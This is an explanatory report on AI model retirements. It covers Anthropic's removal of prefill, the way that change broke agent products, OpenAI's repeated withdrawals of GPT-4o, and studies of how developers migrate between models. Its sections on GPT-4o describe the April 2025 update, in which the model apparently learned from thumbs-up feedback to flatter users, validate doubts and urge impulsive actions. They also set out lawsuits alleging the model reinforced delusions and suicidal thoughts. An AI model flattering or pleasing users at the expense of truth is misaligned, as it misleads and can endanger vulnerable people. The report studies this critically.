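Other products broke even though their developers may never have meant to use prefill. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, build up a list of messages, and sometimes the last one happens to come from the assistant. Older Claude models treated that message as a prefill and continued it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that conversations ending this way had caused silent failures and malformed requests in Agno's toolkit for building agents. From April 2026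 the toolkit automatically added a user message to the end of such conversations.

Users of Google's coding tool Antigravity encountered the same error. In *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user described sessions that ran normally for several turns, used up 130 usage credits, and then crashed. The user suspected that Antigravity was putting an assistant message last. In June 2026, more than four months after Opus 4.6 came out, a frustrated customer guessed in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that at least 70% of requests were failing, and could not tell whether Anthropic or Google was responsible. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a customer of the data company Databricks, reported the error with Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether it was a known limitation.

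Tim Paterson used wrap-around deliberately in CALL 5, while Reuben Borman relied on it in EXEPACK without realising. People depended on prefill in the same two ways. Anthropic's migration advice was useful to those who knew they were using prefill, but less useful to someone whose agent crashed halfway through a task, particularly if another company had written the agent.

The error message correctly explained that the conversation must end with a user message, whereas the DOS 5 message had wrongly reported undamaged files as corrupt.

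### Narrowing a feature or letting it age out

OpenAI's change seems to have applied to models that developers were already using. Pinning a model snapshot would not have protected them, because OpenAI changed the API rather than the model. This was appropriate for fixing a leak, since the older models would otherwise have remained exposed, but the few products that relied on the combined features failed without warning. OpenAI could accept those failures because it removed only a very small part of the feature.

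Prefill would have been harder to narrow. The leak required two features together, and most developers needed only one at a time. With prefill, forcing a format, resuming a text and weakening a refusal all depend on the model continuing from words it did not choose. Anthropic could have accepted only a short list of harmless openings, such as a brace. That would have preserved the most common use, forcing a format, but structured outputs already served it, and people resuming long texts would still have lost the feature.

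Anthropic removed prefill only from new models, which let customers choose when to deal with the change. That choice was temporary, because Anthropic is withdrawing the older models one by one. It still lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as active, and that model will be the only one on Anthropic's own API that accepts prefill once Opus 4.5 retires in January 2027. Intel and Microsoft had tried something similar with PC 2001's rule for new legacy-free machines, but unlike Anthropic, they could not switch off their older products.

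The drawback is that prefill will have remained available somewhere for at least a year after Anthropic first removed it. That delay is harmless when the aim is to tidy up an API, but it would be far too long to leave a serious security hole open.

Anthropic has since tried a compromise on a restriction that it does describe as protective. Recent Claude models return records of their reasoning, called thinking blocks, and developers could send these back after editing the conversation around them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that it is restricting such edits to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output, and that it still supports legitimate uses by other means. The restriction covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, but on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, whose owners are less likely to have old code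 that depends on editing.

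## OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o, 2025 to 2027

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, its main model since May 2024, from ChatGPT, and some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the model back within days, then removed it again in February 2026. The last fixed versions in the API are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

Many people valued GPT-4o for its manner, which was also what critics complained about most. They thought the model was prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Plaintiffs in a series of lawsuits allege that this sycophancy contributed to delusions and suicides.

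### The April 2025 update

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o without changing its name. One of them, which reached users on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

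OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. It gives the model a prompt, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published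 no experiment separating the effects.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation, and the results looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results instead, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

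The trial was unlikely to reveal the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to please people will score well on them. The same kind of feedback had helped to skew the training.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an independent developer, called that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the much fuller one of 2 May, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage.

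In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the trial results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

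The April version was about as easy to withdraw as any unsafe behaviour could be, because it was only a few days old, hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. The rollback removed the recent excess but left any sycophancy that was there before. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical reading of the company's explanations, cites earlier reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions, but notes that nobody knew how often this happened.

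### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

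OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers. Altman also promised users ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

Unlike the old service, the restored one did not always use the model the user had selected. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. Processor makers had done something similar when they made their chips ignore the A20 gate in system management mode. In both cases the makers kept the old behaviour except where it seemed most dangerous.

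Blocking the gate there barely affected its remaining users, but many people wanted GPT-4o specifically for emotional conversations. Wu counted 5,746 posts that asked OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions, a category that also includes changes to safety rules and settings. One subscriber quoted by Nairametrics complained that the model had become so restricted that even discussing Airbnb could set off a warning.

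### Why users wanted to keep it

Lai's peer-reviewed study of the first days of the protest uses 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers checked each post against ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described practical dependence, such as having built creative work around it. About 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the categories.

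Users were often attached to this particular model. One user, who had named the character they talked to, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who thought of the old model as "a friend of my heart" and asked to be able to choose it again.

Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. The share making such demands rose to 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The figures cannot prove that the lack of choice caused the protest, but they suggest that some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model, which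 the company could have handled better even if it was right to remove it.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts using written rules. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

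| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Other posts made specific demands. Among posts that demanded anything, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them (46%), followed by keeping or restoring GPT-4o (42%). Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation, such as releasing the model's weights so that people could run it themselves, and about 1% asked for compensation or similar redress.

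Moving to another model or service was the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts. Lai found the same reluctance to switch in the first week, and argues that users saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system. Developers can often adapt a prompt to a new model, but these users did not believe that a prompt could transfer a relationship to one.

Wu has not finished checking the classification. In an interim check on 200 posts, one person and a group of language models agreed moderately well on the main reasons, but Wu had not yet tested how demands were sorted this way. Both studies also took their posts from a campaign hashtag, so they show why campaigners wanted GPT-4o but little about people who used it quietly or were glad to see it go.

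### What the lawsuits allege

While this campaign was trying to save GPT-4o, other people were suing OpenAI over it. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese archive of corporate incidents, summarises an Associated Press report on seven lawsuits filed on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

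One suit filed that day concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, the plaintiffs blame the version of ChatGPT upgraded to GPT-4o for both his mental illness and his death. They are therefore challenging the model itself, not only its behaviour during the few days of the April update.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. Their main allegations, listed in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), are that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave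 people information about how to harm themselves. In its *Case Update*, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, says that the shared issues include whether GPT-4o is a defective product. The judge's order did not decide whether the claims were true.

The litigation grew quickly in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas did so as well.

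Tech Justice Law and lawyers working with it filed four of the October complaints, which they expect to join the coordinated cases. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The group had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI.

Two other private suits followed the February order. In June a mother sued, blaming the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had written a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

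These make at least 29 complaints, but the total is a poor measure of the case against GPT-4o because one of the October suits is about the collection of children's data, and the states' complaints also cover tax advice and autonomous agents. None of these accounts reports a verdict, or a ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of the deaths. OpenAI has conceded only that the kind of behaviour it saw in April 2025 can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

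### Was the harm overstated?

About 13% of the posts that made demands in Wu's study objected to critics portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or dismissing them in similar ways. Some users in Lai's study credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression.

Their position has some merit. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and any service of that size will include many people in crisis. To show that GPT-4o made matters worse, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who used another model or none, and the lawsuits do not include such a comparison. The worst version was in use for only a few days. But a model can comfort most of its users and still be dangerous to a few, so users' gratitude is weak evidence that nobody came to harm.

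VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a more aggressive argument from a critic named Terre, who saw the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of the model's danger. He argued that people resisted its retirement because it had become so good at satisfying their preferences. This may be true of some users, but it is hard to disprove, since Terre could treat any objection to the retirement as further evidence. It also doesn't fit well with users who wanted the model for their work, or who mainly objected to losing a choice they had paid for.

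*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) provides the best evidence about the successors. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user seeks emotional support, including two about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers ran each conversation five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, with the same user messages and instructions. They used a language model to score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

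| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries were not statistically significant. The newer models recognised crises better but were more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis when the child first disclosed it, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

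In these results, GPT-4o was less reliable at noticing danger, which matters most to the people the lawsuits describe. But the newer model was worse on one measure of safety, so users who disliked GPT-4o's successors were not simply resisting an improvement.

The study is less convincing as an answer to people who said newer models had lost their warmth. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for differences to show. A scripted exchange of ten messages cannot reproduce months of shared history. The researchers also tested the smallest GPT-5 model through the API, whereas the campaigners had used ChatGPT and OpenAI was moving most of them to GPT-5.2. None of the scores measured sycophancy directly. Experiments have linked warmth to sycophancy, so a reply that users found less warm may sometimes have been more honest.

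### The 2026 retirement and the figure of 0.1%

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced, with 15 days' notice, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons. It had responded to people who preferred GPT-4o by improving the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Most people had also switched to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day. OpenAI added that retiring models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

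The percentage sounds tiny, but ChatGPT is very large. OpenAI did not publish the number of people behind it. If it applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, it would come to

500,000,000 × 0.001 = 500,000 people

This is only a rough guide. ChatGPT may have grown by January 2026, which would raise the number, but OpenAI's figure is for daily users, who are fewer than weekly users. Several hundred thousand people a day seems a reasonable guess.

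The figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, but "users" appears to include everyone on the free service. If, for example, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The count excludes free users who wanted GPT-4o and anyone who had cancelled a subscription after August.

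A daily figure also undercounts occasional users, since someone who used GPT-4o once a week would appear in it on only one day in seven. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the default, so users had to choose GPT-4o deliberately, and those without a strong preference would have stopped using it. That supports OpenAI's point that most users had moved on. But the remaining users probably cared about the model more than the average user, and the percentage does not measure how much they would lose.

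OpenAI's published reasons for the retirement were the readiness of the successors and low usage. It did not mention safety. On the same day it removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, none of which had caused a comparable controversy, so the retirement was probably partly routine. But safety may also have played some part. Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Lawsuits alleging that the model was defective would also have given OpenAI an obvious reason not to announce that it was withdrawing the model because it was dangerous, though this is speculation about motive.

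### Why the API kept GPT-4o longer

OpenAI said in its January announcement that nothing would change in the API for the time being. It did not explain why it treated the API and ChatGPT differently, but the two services handle a retired model in different ways. ChatGPT moved old conversations to a newer model automatically, so people could continue them. A program that requests a retired model by name gets an error, and its developer needs time to test a replacement.

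OpenAI also gave some organisations longer. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that they had set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes GPT-4o as retired but also lists it among the older models that administrators can turn on.

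| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | End date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | None in advance | 7 August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, for paying subscribers | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

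The version of GPT-4o that most campaigners wanted did not remain available through the API. Developers had been able to use the ChatGPT model under the name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that this name stopped working on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement in ChatGPT. After that, the API offered only older, dated snapshots of GPT-4o, the newest from November 2024. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring its later improvements to a dated version, but Wu found that it never released one.

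This makes it harder to infer OpenAI's views on safety from the API. The remaining snapshots were older than the April 2025 update. Still, several lawsuits concern GPT-4o more broadly, and another company could have used a 2024 snapshot to build a companion app for the same vulnerable people. Leaving the snapshots available for another 11 months would have been strange if OpenAI had considered every version of GPT-4o too dangerous for the public. It may have thought them safe enough, or expected developers to add their own protections.

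The May 2024 snapshot is no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI probably shut it down on 23 October 2026, a date that appears in *Deprecation notice*, a forum discussion of the many older models OpenAI was withdrawing that year. OpenAI will shut down the other two snapshots on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

OpenAI announced that last date three months in advance, half the notice promised in its policy. The policy allows a faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI mentions none in its entry for GPT-4o. The announcement also covers GPT-4.1, so a specific worry about GPT-4o is less likely to explain the short notice. OpenAI made the announcement on the day the eight states sued, probably by coincidence. By the end of October, a developer had started a thread on OpenAI's forum complaining that the shutdown came "without required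 notice".

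## What happens to applications when a model is retired or replaced

The developer who complained about getting three months' notice for GPT-4o instead of the promised six presumably thought the extra time would have helped. Kim's study of open-source projects, published in September 2026, is the best available evidence on whether longer notice helps.

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) whose messages named a retired model and used a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories and compared them with the shutdown dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned something the provider had already shut down.

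Keyword matching produces false matches, so two researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. The rest included commits that updated a list of models or mentioned a model's name for an unrelated reason. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the share of late migrations from 72% to an estimated 82%.

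A migration is late if it came after the shutdown date, when requests to the model should already have been failing. Half of the migrations came more than 39 days after shutdown. Only 9% of the late migrations came within a week of shutdown, and 55% within three months.

The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up their code after it was retired. Others may have had a failure and not mentioned it. If the 40% holds for the whole collection, about a third of all migrations were repairs made after the model had been retired.

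The study covers only public code, and only developers who named the old model when they described their change. Projects that broke and were never repaired do not appear. Companies with paying customers may be more careful than hobbyists, but Kim found no sign that popular projects did better than obscure ones, even after excluding projects that mainly keep lists of models.

### Does longer notice help?

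Developers with more warning were late less often. After the correction for false matches, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. The table shows uncorrected figures for some individual retirements.

| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Migrations found | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
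| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model that relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the notice period, and obtained a coefficient of −1.52. Doubling the notice therefore multiplies the odds by

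2^(−1.52) ≈ 0.35

The odds are the number of late migrations for each one made in time. If 90% of migrations are late, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the notice would cut them to about 3.1 to 1, so 76% would still be late. Correcting for false matches changes the coefficient to −1.36 and the multiplier to 0.39.

This is an association, and a provider that doubled its notice might not get exactly this result. The longest notice was for the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots. Developers who used it had to rewrite code instead of just changing a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead. Without that case, the pattern is much weaker. OpenAI's standard notice of six months looks only somewhat better in the table than Anthropic's 60 days.

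The calculation also overstates the precision of the result. It uses thousands of commits, but every commit linked to the same retirement had the same length of notice, and there were only about a dozen retirements. When Kim compared retirements instead of commits, longer notice still went with fewer late migrations, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

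Part of the effect comes from the extra time alone. A developer who changes models now and then, without reading announcements, is more likely to switch before the shutdown if it is a year away. Longer notice would therefore help even if the announcement persuaded nobody.

A firm shutdown date also seems to affect when developers migrate. In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Developers moved away from the model at a steady rate from February to July, with no rush around either date. By contrast, in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Kim counted 25 times as many commits as in a typical week beforehand. Google's engineers had made a similar distinction internally between advisory and compulsory deprecation. But Kim could not tell whether Google switched Gemini 2.0 Flash off gradually, which would also explain the lack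 of a rush.

Kim found 85 repositories that had been through at least two model retirements. Developers migrated late in 73% of cases at the first retirement and 73% at later ones, but they reacted faster after the first, with the median delay falling from 45 days to 22.

### What broke and what it took to repair

The usual failure was easy to notice. The provider's server returned a "model does not exist" error, and the feature stopped working.

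In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, however, error-handling code had hidden the failure. Programmers often write such code to keep a product running when something breaks. When the model disappeared, the code returned an apology from the chatbot, an empty result or a made-up default instead of an error. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. One developer found that an analysis feature had been failing for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

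These silent failures are the most worrying result in the study, because a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one. They are also easy to undercount, since developers don't write commits to fix failures they haven't noticed.

Most repairs were small. Judging by the 94% figure for names written into source code, developers usually had to find the old name and replace it. In 26% of migrations, the name was in at least three files. Sometimes replacing the name was not enough because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted.

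More complex products took much more code to migrate. About 78% of the applications only sent prompts to a model, and their median migration added six lines of code. The median was 63 lines for agents and other products in which the model used tools, and 155 for products that looked up documents before replying. It was 693 for products built on a fine-tuned model, because developers had to repeat the fine-tuning on a new model. No group was much more likely than the others to migrate on time.

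Some developers send all their requests through a translator such as LiteLLM or a similar layer that makes it easier to change models. Kim concludes that this makes the repair smaller, but the median project with such a layer added 20 lines, while the median project without one added eight. Perhaps larger projects are more likely to have a layer. Of the projects that had one, 70% were still late.

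Only 8% of migrations that named a new model went to a different provider. Providers therefore lose few customers by retiring models, at least among these projects, and have little commercial reason to give longer notice. But the main cost of longer notice would be running old models for a few more months.

Providers could also give better notice. Some developers in the study learned of a retirement only from the error message, and an e-mail is no use if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Kim suggests putting a warning in the API's replies, where the program can record it. OpenAI now lists shutdown dates in a form that programs can check, which developers had requested on its forum.

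Providers could also schedule short outages, as Google's engineers do to find unknown users of internal systems. Turning the old model off for an hour, a month before its shutdown, would expose many forgotten dependencies while the provider could still switch it back on. The outages would also interrupt service for paying customers, so providers would need to announce them in advance.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

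On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced what Kim calls the largest set of retirements so far, with six months' notice. The models due to shut down on 23 October included o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the older GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns, so the retirement presumably went ahead. Kim had collected the data before then, so could not measure the effects.

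OpenAI explained that it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. It did not mention safety.

If developers behaved as they had in OpenAI's earlier retirements, about two thirds of the migrations would come after 23 October. At the pace in Kim's study, many of those would still be incomplete in January 2027.

OpenAI also withdrew customers' fine-tuned versions of several models, and these customers had the most work to do. It had recommended that those who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano use GPT-5.4 nano as their new base. OpenAI has since announced that GPT-5.4 nano will shut down on 1 April 2027, little more than five months after GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning as well. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to train new versions, although the versions they already have will work until OpenAI retires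 the underlying model.

### What providers promise

The main providers give quite different amounts of notice. The information on Google comes from Kim's study. Microsoft is included because it also sells access to other companies' models. Its terms are in its own *Model retirements*.

| Provider | Notice for most models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | At least 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; faster if safety or compliance requires it |
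| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Cloud platforms that offer Claude may have different dates |
| Google | An earliest possible shutdown date | At least 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | A retirement date 18 months after launch | Shorter notice for security or compliance problems |

Besides giving 60 days' notice before it retires a model, Anthropic publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model. For some current models that date is 1 September 2027. Customers who plan around these dates have much longer than 60 days to prepare, but Google's experience with Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that few people treat an earliest possible date as a deadline.

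Microsoft's terms limit a model to existing customers twelve months after launch, six months before its planned retirement. This keeps new products from coming to depend on a model due for retirement, the way new programs came to depend on the A20 gate.

Providers set their own promised notice periods and can change them. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy did not mention image models separately. In June 2026, OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would retire GPT Image 1.5. The policy now allows three months' notice for image models, and in November OpenAI gave exactly that for GPT Image 2.

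A model has usually lost most of its peak revenue share by the time its developer announces its retirement. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line. A leading model's share of revenue typically halved within 12 weeks. Model developers announced a retirement after a median of 11 months, when the model had about a fortieth of its peak share, and ended the service after 16 months. GPT-5 fits this timeline, since OpenAI released it in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026.

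Retiring a model with a small market share can still affect many people. The whole market on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a leading model's first year, so the typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o was similarly misleading. The remaining customers may also be those who find it hardest to switch. Leading models did not lose share with age in translation, and the researchers expect large companies that have formally tested a model to leave it more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do.

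If a provider gives long notice before retiring an unsafe model, people can go on using it until the notice runs out. The exceptions for safety let OpenAI and Microsoft give less notice, but Kim's results suggest that many products would then break. A provider would have to judge whether the danger was worse than the failures.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Getting a product running again is only part of a migration, because a new model can accept every request and still behave differently in ways that matter to the product. In November 2026, developers on OpenAI's forum were discussing a plea to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

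OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to the old and new models and compare the replies before they switch. Few developers in Kim's study seem to have done anything like this, as only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's answers. Anyone who migrated after the shutdown could no longer run the old model and would have needed saved replies for comparison. In October 2026, someone on the forum was searching for archived replies from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

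Even a careful developer may not know what to test, because a product can depend on behaviour that its prompt never asks for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied these missing requirements. For example, the developer of a travel assistant might never ask it to mention visas, because the current model already does. Hyrum's law describes the same dependence on unspecified behaviour in software.

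The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each included half of the requirements for a task, then checked the replies against all of them. Another language model did most of the checking, and it agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time in a sample.

The first tests covered GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being asked. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary. They were much worse at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather.

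Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved results. But the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements not stated in the prompt, almost twice the share for requirements that were stated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. OpenAI had given both versions the same name, apart from the date.

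Writing down every requirement only partly solves the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. An automatic method that chose which requirements to include, leaving out those the model already met, improved results by 4.8% on average. But a developer would have to run it again for each new model, and it can only handle requirements that somebody has thought of.

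*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose software answers business questions by searching databases, had to replace its model twice. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to a preview of GPT-4.5. OpenAI then withdrew the preview with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

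With the original prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and the GPT-4.5 preview passed 97.3%. The newer models sometimes treated a column called TIMES_LATE as being about time, though it presumably counted late payments. GPT-4.1 often did not sort results by date when a customer asked how something had changed "over time". GPT-4.5 sometimes added a remark, which Tursio's software could not read.

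These percentages are small, but the product makes an average of 33 model calls per question, so there are many chances for an error. The comparison also favours the oldest model, because Tursio had adjusted its prompts until that model passed everything.

OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less about what developers meant. This broke prompts that had relied on the guessing, though many developers would consider the change an improvement. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The company also built a set of 110 questions from its customers' work to prepare for the next model change. If it still uses GPT-4.1, it will need to switch by 14 January 2027.

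### A better model with different mistakes

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The new version can have many regressions and still be better on average if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces.

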